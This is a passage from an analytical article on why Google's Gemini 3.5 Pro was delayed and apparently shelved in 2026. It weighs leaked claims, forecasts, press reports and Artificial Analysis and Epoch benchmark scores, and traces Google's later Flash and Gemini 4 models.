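Epoch's data also allow a rough estimate of how many months Google was behind. The top score rose by 11 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Fable 5, so the 6-point gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 represents five to six months of progress. The lag is shorter if measured from when rivals first reached Gemini 3.1 Pro's level, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had passed it in early February, four months before Fable 5. On 18 June, FutureSearch's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026) put Google DeepMind six to nine months behind, which seems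 too pessimistic given Epoch's data.

Losing first place was common. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* shows that Google's model ranked first of 147 on the index when it came out in November 2025. No model has kept the lead for much more than three months since GPT-4, which led for about a year.

### Mollick's two complaints

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes about AI, said on 6 June that Google was updating its Pro models too slowly. Release dates support him. Gemini 3.1 Pro was then 107 days old, and since its release OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Google was keeping to its usual pace, but its rivals had begun releasing models faster. Google had taken five months to get from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro and another three to reach Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a June release of Gemini 3.5 Pro would have fitted the pattern.

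On 18 June Mollick went further and said that Google had no public frontier model. Whether that was true depends on how close to the top a model has to be to count as frontier. Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points behind Opus 4.8 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, about the same margin by which it had taken the lead in February. On version 4.1, released two days earlier, Google's best model was 6 points behind Opus 4.8 and slightly behind an open-weight model. Mollick's judgment was reasonable for general capability, although Google still led on particular tests, such as understanding images. Anthropic's best model was not public that day either, because the government's directive had forced the company to switch it off.

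Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products for developers, replied to Mollick by pointing to Gemini 3.5 Pro. His reply shows that Google still presented the model as its next step at the frontier, but it doesn't contradict Mollick, who was talking about models the public could use. Kilpatrick gave no score, and one would expect an employee to express confidence in a coming product whether it was strong or weak.

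Kahn (2026) made a similar case in the business press a few days later. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, published on 23 June, he wrote that Google's top models often ranked outside the top five on various leaderboards and had fallen behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax. The Artificial Analysis index supports him on Zhipu but not on MiniMax, whose M3 model scored below both Google models on version 4.0 (54.7 points) and version 4.1 (44 points). Kahn may have had other leaderboards in mind.

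### The employees quoted by synthwavedd

The earlier complaints concerned models that outsiders could test. On 19 June the X account synthwavedd quoted unnamed DeepMind employees as calling Gemini 3.5 Pro itself "not the step change we need".

No outsider could check the quotation. The employees were anonymous, and the remark came without a score, an example of the model's work or a description of the version they had used. Google had said in May that it was using the model internally, so DeepMind had staff who could judge it, but it is unknown whether synthwavedd had spoken to them.

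Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, announced on 17 June that he was leaving for OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). Within days, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced a move to Anthropic. These departures make low morale at DeepMind plausible, but they are weak evidence about a particular model. Kahn noted that neither man had publicly given a reason. He suspected that Jumper left for a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, which may have nothing to do with Gemini 3.5 Pro.

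Better-sourced reports of the same mood appeared a month later. Axios's *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) quoted an employee as saying "We're behind", referring to the capabilities of Google's models compared with those of its competitors. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini delay exposes a deeper problem* (2026) reported that Axios had spoken to six current and former employees and that Google disputed the account. This makes it more likely that synthwavedd had passed on a real opinion from inside the laboratory, but it doesn't confirm the remark about Gemini 3.5 Pro.

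Even if the quotation is genuine, it doesn't establish the model's rank. "Step change" compares the new model with what Google needed, and an employee who wanted to overtake Fable 5 could have said the same of a model that only matched Opus 4.8. The post also appeared eight days after the Geeky Gadgets article on the supposed benchmarks, when the idea that the model was disappointing was already circulating. It would be a mistake to treat the post and the article as independent confirmations without knowing where either came from.

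### Was Google waiting for a safety review?

The commentator Andrew Curran guessed that safety review explained the wait for Gemini 3.5 Pro. If he was right, the wait was not evidence that the model was weak, and might even have meant it was strong, since more capable models need more checking.

The guess was plausible in June. The government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over its safeguards, which gave every developer a reason to test its own safeguards more thoroughly. FutureSearch also observed that DeepMind tended to hold back Deep Think, its strongest reasoning mode, for extra safety review. But Google had set its June target before the Fable 5 trouble began and had not publicly attributed any delay to a review. There was also little delay to explain yet, because the month Pichai had promised was not over.

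A company may also spend weeks testing safeguards on a disappointing model while its engineers are still trying to improve the model's code. The safety explanation therefore made the long wait weaker evidence that the model was bad, but gave no reason to think it was good.

### FutureSearch's forecast

The most detailed case for optimism came from the forecasting company FutureSearch, which on 18 June published numerical predictions for a model that its author could not test. Its headline forecasts, with the ranges it considered 80% likely, were:

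| Question | Forecast | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | 1 July | 23 June to 6 August |
| Epoch's index, with Deep Think | 160 | 156 to 162 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 61 | 55 to 67 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 49.9% | 46% to 55% |
| Terminal-Bench | 83.8% | 77% to 88% |

These are predictions, not results for Gemini 3.5 Pro. FutureSearch expected the model to finish a point behind Fable 5 on Epoch's index, and roughly level with GPT-5.5 Pro and Opus 4.8. That forecast depended on Deep Think. Without it, FutureSearch wrote, the model "drops a tier".

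FutureSearch's separate forecast for the Artificial Analysis index was bolder, with a median of 62.17. FutureSearch considered the model "highly likely to contend for or outright take the frontier lead". It reasoned that a Pro model should beat the Flash model of its own generation, in this case Gemini 3.5 Flash, and that Google's earlier Pro models had usually launched at or near first place. It also expected Deep Think to add gains in scientific reasoning and in reliability on long jobs. The main risks it listed were about measurement, such as Artificial Analysis testing the model only without Deep Think.

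The argument starts from misread scores. FutureSearch gave Flash about 50 points "in its default configuration" and 55 at the "high" setting. But Artificial Analysis had measured 55 at the high setting in May, on version 4.0 of its index, and the 50 appears to be the same model's score on version 4.1. FutureSearch also placed Fable 5 between 60 and 65 depending on the configuration, but those are the model's scores on the two versions of the index.

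The error greatly affects the conclusion. Interpolating between FutureSearch's published percentiles gives Gemini 3.5 Pro about a 70% chance of beating 60 points, Fable 5's score on version 4.1, but only about a 27% chance of beating 64.9, Fable 5's score on version 4.0. The forecast was officially about version 4.1, but the 55 points it used as Flash's best score came from version 4.0, which gives higher scores. With Flash at 50 instead of 55, Gemini 3.5 Pro would have needed to beat it by 12 points rather than 7 to reach the median.

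Epoch's data suggest a lower score than FutureSearch's 160. In those data, Gemini 3 Pro scores 2.7 points above Gemini 3 Flash. The same gap in the next generation would have put Gemini 3.5 Pro between 157 and 158, a little below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One earlier pair of models is weak evidence for a prediction, and Deep Think could have raised the score. But reaching 160 would have required a much larger gap between Pro and Flash, or a large contribution from Deep Think.

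On 7 August, a day after the range of its release forecast ended, FutureSearch graded the forecast as a miss. It said it had assumed that Google launches products a few weeks after announcing them, which works if only practical preparations remain. It had noticed that Google released Flash in May while holding back Pro, but had read this as caution about deployment. After Bloomberg's July report about the model's coding, FutureSearch concluded that Pro had not been good enough. It had also written in June that Google is notorious for announcing products at I/O and shipping them much later, or never, yet its forecast allowed only six weeks beyond the promised month.

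FutureSearch moved its median release date to 20 September, with a range from 16 August to 15 December, but did not change its capability forecasts. This is a little hard to defend, because if the model was too weak to release in June, the June forecast of its abilities had probably been too high for the version that existed then. However, a later version might still have reached the predicted scores, and in August there was no released model to check the forecasts against.

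### Speed, price and distribution

Other observers thought speed, price and reach mattered more for Google than first place. In May, Buntz (2026) argued in *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash scores within two points of Anthropic’s flagship* that Flash complicated the story of a two-way contest between Anthropic and OpenAI, because it came close to Opus 4.7 at roughly a third of the price.

Speed was the strongest part of this case. Artificial Analysis measured Flash at more than 280 tokens per second, and Google said it was four times as fast as other frontier models. Even the older Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 1.6 minutes of generation time per task on version 4.1 of the index, compared with 3.7 for GPT-5.5 and 6.4 for Opus 4.8. A company that puts a model into a search engine has good reason to value speed more than a few points on an index.

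Flash's price advantage was less secure. Running all of version 4.0 cost $1,552 with Flash, compared with $3,357 with GPT-5.5 and $5,117 with Opus 4.7 at their highest settings. But GPT-5.5 at medium effort cost only $1,199, and Flash cost 75% more to run than Gemini 3.1 Pro, largely because it took more turns on long tasks. Chinese models were cheaper still. GLM-5.2 scored about a point more than Flash on version 4.1 and cost roughly $0.46 per task, compared with $0.99 for GPT-5.5.

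FutureSearch expected Google to remain "the cheap seat at the frontier" with Gemini 3.5 Pro, reasoning that even double the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro would be half the price of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. This is wrong for Opus, because doubling Gemini 3.1 Pro's prices gives $4 per million input tokens and $24 per million output tokens, while Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25.

Observers also disagreed about how good Flash was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is*, found that it did much worse on outsiders' benchmarks than on the ones Google had listed. It did poorly on CursorBench and barely improved on its predecessor on WeirdML, though it came third on Vals AI's real-world tasks. In late May, Chatbot Arena voters ranked it ninth for text overall and, within that category, first for mathematics and 31st for coding.

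Kahn thought that Google could play "not to lose", because with billions of users it only needed to more or less match its rivals' technology. But he thought this strategy was unlikely to attract or keep the best researchers. Investors took the departures seriously, and Google's shares fell by more than 5% on Monday 22 June.

Google was most clearly failing to win programmers. FutureSearch put Google's share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, at about half of Anthropic's, and expected Gemini 3.5 Pro to take only 2.5% of the coding traffic there in its first week. Most of Google's coding customers use its own tools and don't appear in those figures. Weakness among programmers also doesn't establish that Google was losing overall, since a company can do very well from search and advertising without them. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini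 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put a Google model back in first place on a newer version of the index.

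## What later evidence showed about Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google never released Gemini 3.5 Pro or published a score for it, so nobody can check the June ranking against official results. The later evidence comes mostly from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. It supports the claim that the model was weak at coding and suggests that Google thought it wasn't good enough to release, but it includes very little about reasoning or long tasks.

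### From June to July

In late June, Business Insider reported that Google had moved the launch to July. IT之家, citing the report, wrote that Google wanted more time to collect feedback from early testers and adjust the model. One source said Google was also looking for more examples of real business use. Google had already acted on complaints about Gemini 3.5 Flash, including that it used up tokens too quickly.

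Testers' feedback can improve a good model as well as a bad one, so this explanation was little evidence of the model's quality. The same report predicted that the new model would improve at long texts and at running agents, whereas Horsey had listed long tasks as a weakness two weeks earlier. Both could be right, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was so poor at long professional jobs that its successor could improve a great deal and still trail Fable 5.

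### Bloomberg's account of the coding problem

Li's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* quotes Bloomberg's report of 16 July that Google was "taking time to try to improve" the model's capabilities, particularly in coding. In late June the company had changed Gemini's training data in the hope of improving its coding, but the results were disappointing.

Ten current and former employees described frustration inside Google and a fear of losing ground to Anthropic and OpenAI, but only one person described the failed data change, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*.

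A data change in late June with results by mid-July doesn't look like the restart from scratch that Universe of AI described that month. Google more likely continued training an existing model on new material. Universe of AI may have heard a garbled account of Gemini 4. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, first mentioned that model publicly on its July earnings call and said its pre-training was under way.

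Bloomberg's report is the best support for any part of the June article, but it doesn't confirm any leaked benchmark. Published accounts of the report give no score and don't compare Gemini 3.5 Pro with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, and Li wrote that it was unclear how Google's latest models were doing in other areas. Coding was also the easiest to guess of the three weaknesses Horsey named, because Pichai had said publicly in May that Google was "a bit behind" the frontier in agentic coding, where a model works through a programming job by itself. He linked this to Google's lack of a coding product that would generate the kind of data its competitors get from theirs.

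Reporters also described causes within Google. eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026) said that teams in DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and consumer products all contribute to AI development and have to coordinate. According to Li, Google's engineers were short of computing capacity for their own AI coding tools, and some believed that people should write all important code. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro* added that Google was merging its coding tools under Antigravity. These reports make a coding problem more plausible but don't measure its severity.

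Low morale was another suggested cause, which Google denied. ETtoday's *Gemini 3.5 Pro為何遲遲未登場？* (2026), summarizing the Axios report, cites Google's figures that fewer people left its AI teams in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier and that more than nine in ten candidates accepted its offers for AI roles. These figures are evidence against a mass departure, but they don't show whether the people who left were important to Gemini. A former DeepMind employee gave Axios a more technical explanation, saying that after ChatGPT appeared, Google put its resources into defending search and was slow to prioritize AI agents.

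Google neither confirmed nor denied the coding problem in its reply to Bloomberg. A spokesperson said the company was "currently testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model, and other models with partners". According to eWeek's fuller quotation, the spokesperson also mentioned productive talks with the US government on model testing. That slightly supports Andrew Curran's guess in June that safety review explained the wait, although the spokesperson didn't say the talks were delaying anything. Google released the upgraded Flash model five days later.

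No source links the delay to the leak that preceded it. IT之家, Search Engine Journal, Li and eWeek don't mention the June article in their accounts of the Business Insider and Bloomberg reports. It would be odd for Google to hold back a flagship model because of a video summary without scores. If the two are connected, it is more likely that both resulted from the model really being disappointing at coding.

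Hsiao (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing*, wrote on 17 July that the delay was strengthening a view among investors and Google's own researchers that the company was falling behind in coding.

### The SemiAnalysis estimate

SemiAnalysis, which sells research on chips and AI to investors, published the most specific estimate of the model's quality. In a client note of 9 July, it put Gemini 3.5 Pro at "roughly Opus 4.5 level", three versions behind the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic was selling in June. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) made the note public on 7 August in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, which was mainly about the growth of GCP, Google's cloud business.

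Kan and colleagues cited "industry chatter" as the basis for their estimate. They described no test and gave no score, so the estimate has the same weakness as the June article. The chatter could have included that article, which had been circulating for four weeks.

As a general ranking, the estimate is hard to believe. Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten Opus 4.6 by four points on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, and Opus 4.5 presumably scored no higher than its successor. A Gemini 3.5 Pro at that level would have been worse than the Pro model Google had been selling since February, and probably worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash too. The estimate makes more sense if the chatter was about coding or agent work, where Claude models tended to do better than Gemini models of the same age. Kan and colleagues also judged Gemini 3.5 Pro worse than GLM-5.2, which was about level with 3.5 Flash. That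 is easier to believe, because it requires only that the new Pro model was no real improvement on Flash.

Logan Kilpatrick of Google called the analysis "superficial". That is fair for the estimate of 3.5 Pro, whose only support was a remark about chatter. But his criticism isn't evidence that the model was better than SemiAnalysis thought.

The rest of the article is a better test of the firm's judgment because it contains a prediction. Two days earlier, Google had changed DeepMind's leadership: co-founder Demis Hassabis withdrew from daily operations, Jeff Dean, one of the leaders of Gemini, left to start a company, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technologist, took over. Kan and colleagues inferred that nobody at Google was excited about Gemini 4 and wrote that the company's odds of reaching the state of the art again had "dropped to zero". Less than twelve weeks later, a Gemini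 4 model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. They may still have been right about 3.5 Pro, but they were clearly too willing to infer a model's quality from staff departures.

### Three Flash models

While the Pro model stayed in testing, Google released three Flash models in 43 days. *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) lists the release dates as 21 July for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 13 August for 3.7 Flash and 2 September for 3.8 Flash. By these dates, Geeky Gadgets announced the launch of 3.7 Flash two days before it happened.

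Gemini 3.6 Flash was faster than 3.5 Flash but no more capable. Artificial Analysis gave it 50 points, the same as its predecessor, and found that it took an average of 1.3 minutes per task, less than half as long as before. 快科技's *谷歌Gemini跌出全球排名前十* (2026) reported that Google had dropped out of the global top ten. Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked 12th for front-end coding on Arena (formerly LM Arena) with 1,537 points, and Kimi K3 ranked first with 1,677. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Gemini's page to Kimi's 31% of the time.

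Gemini 3.8 Flash was a much larger advance, scoring 59 points. In June, that score would have ranked second on the same version of the index, behind Fable 5's 60. By September it ranked tenth, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Google had almost reached the June frontier with a small model, but its rivals had also improved. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Google seventh among companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai.

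Google's launch table for 3.8 Flash covers all three areas in Horsey's article and includes GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two rival models in the article. It has no results for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

| Test | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 89.4% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software projects) | 73.7% | 72.7% | 74.0% |
| HLE-Verified (academic questions) | 54.9% | 54.5% | 54.4% |
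| GDPval-AA v2 (professional jobs, Elo) | 1,545 | 1,710 | 1,824 |
| OSWorld-2.0 (operating a computer) | 59.0% | 62.6% | 75.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (longer agent jobs) | 19.1% | 37.3% | 51.8% |

The first three rows are effectively ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved fewer than one in eight DeepSWE problems, so Google had closed a very large gap in one of its weakest areas. Shao reports that the error ranges of 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 overlap on this test, and that 3.8 Flash cost $2.36 per task while Opus 5 cost $11.84. The last three rows are more like what the June article reported. On professional jobs, the Elo gaps imply that 3.8 Flash would win 28% of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol and 17% with Opus 5.

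Weak coding reportedly held back the Pro model, and Google largely fixed that weakness in a Flash model within seven weeks of Bloomberg's report. Shao relays an explanation from the Wall Street Journal's sources that a Flash model takes less computing to modify, so several research teams can try different approaches at once, while every change to a Pro model uses more of a limited computing supply. Google also had commercial reasons to favor Flash, which Pichai called the company's "workhorse" series.

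### Why Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 55 to 50

Gemini 3.5 Flash didn't change between May and July, but its score on the Artificial Analysis index fell from about 55 to 50 when the index switched to version 4.1 in June. Scores for the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI fell by about as much. Google's new model, 3.6 Flash, also scored 50, so it was level with 3.5 Flash, but comparing that score with 3.5 Flash's May score would make the new model look worse.

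For the new version, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, because the best models all scored so high that it no longer distinguished them. It switched to newer, harder tests of command-line work and customer service. It also reset the scale of its professional-jobs test so that 1,000 points represented human performance.

A larger drop followed in September. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 59 points when it came out on the 2nd and 41 by the 30th, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had started the summer at 57, was down to 30. Artificial Analysis had revised the index again, first on 4 September, when it removed the science test GPQA and added two tests built on long professional documents and files. By the end of the month, Terminal-Bench 4.0 had also taken the place of Terminal-Bench 2.1. In Google's own results, 3.8 Flash scored 70.3 points less on the newer Terminal-Bench.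 If Artificial Analysis got similar results and kept the 16% weight that the older test had in June, this replacement alone lowered the index score by

0.16 × (89.4 − 19.1) ≈ 11 points

out of the 18 that the model lost.

Artificial Analysis made the September changes partly to prevent companies from tuning their models to the index. It raised the combined weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% to 40%.

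### What became of Gemini 3.5 Pro

In mid-July, Search Engine Journal found no entry for Gemini 3.5 Pro in the release notes for Google's developer interface. On 3 September, Google's website still listed it as "coming soon", according to Shao. The clearest evidence is Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, which names Gemini 3.1 Pro as Google's previous model above the Flash class. Google had gone from 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 without releasing a Pro model in between.

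Google doesn't seem to have announced a cancellation. Kan and colleagues wrote on 7 August that Google had "silently canceled" the model, three days before Geeky Gadgets reported the same. IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) relayed the claim more cautiously, saying that Google might have shelved the model internally. It also noted that Pichai had told investors he was confident Gemini would stay among the leaders.

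The most informative account came from The Wall Street Journal, which reported, according to Shao's summary, that Google discarded internal candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash. This suggests that several versions existed, any of which an early tester could have seen.

It also matters for the June ranking, but how much depends on which Flash model Google used for comparison. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 50 on version 4.1 of the index, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and about 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A candidate only slightly better than 3.5 Flash would have been well behind both rivals, as Horsey wrote, while one that only matched 3.8 Flash, which scored 59, would have been about level with them. The first case is more likely for the June model, because Google released 3.8 Flash almost three months later. Each new Flash model also raised the standard the Pro model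 had to meet, so a version good enough to release in June might no longer have been worth releasing in September.

Gemini 4 Argon is unlikely to be Gemini 3.5 Pro under a new name. In July, partners were already testing 3.5 Pro while Google was still pre-training Gemini 4.

The only public evidence of the model's abilities is the samples from Arena. IT之家 describes a screenshot from a user named Harshith, who wrote that the site had removed Gemini 3.5 Pro after 30 minutes, leaving time for only one SVG test. The names on Arena entries can also be misleading. According to 卜, Google later confirmed that a model that appeared there on 15 September as "3.8 Flash" was Gemini 4 Argon.

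### Gemini 4

Argon, which Google offered to selected users from 30 September, scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index and tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The score was 12 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash's and 23 above Gemini 3.1 Pro's on the same version of the index, and it returned Google to the top three companies. Artificial Analysis' product page, *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, ranked Argon 8th of 223, probably because the page counted rivals' models at several effort settings.

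Argon improved most where Gemini had been weakest. It scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 53 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro. 卜 counted 12 outright first places for Argon in Google's own table of 18 tests, including DeepSWE, where it scored 77.9%. Argon trailed GPT-6 Astra by 10.5 points on both FrontierSWE, another software engineering test, and a set of scientific command-line tasks.

Google said that it had given Argon its largest pre-training run so far, which may well explain much of the gain. A larger run would normally give a model more factual knowledge, but Artificial Analysis found that Argon answered 50% of its factual questions correctly, five points less than Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Argon seldom guessed. When it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 15% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra, and otherwise responded that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis attributed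 the higher index score to this caution and to better tool use. Developers usually teach both in the later stages of training, so the size of the pre-training run is probably not the whole explanation.

Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, a day after the firm introduced that version. It scored 59, nine points more than Argon. The four tests it led, out of nine, cover academic questions, scientific work at the command line, factual knowledge and business automation, and carry 45% of the index's weight. Carbon was three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the firm's index of coding agents, but Artificial Analysis still singled out that result because Google had historically done badly at coding. Carbon also trailed models from Meta, SpaceXAI and Moonshot in a test of long office projects.

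Like Argon, Carbon was open only to selected users when it took the lead. Google released it more widely on 10 November, and it had lost first place within about a week. The table below shows how Google's best model ranked from July onward. Scores are comparable only between rows with the same version of the index.

| Date in 2026 | Google's best model | Index version | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
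| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 4.1 | 50 | Outside the top ten |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1 | 59 | Tenth |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3.2 | 53 | Level with GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 | 59 | First |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | 5 | 61 | Third |

At the start of December, Neon was Google's highest-ranked model, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Neon costs $6.44 per task on the index, compared with $7.76 for Carbon at its standard price, and generates text about twice as fast. On coding agents, Neon scored 59, one point more than both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, at less than half of Fable's cost per task.
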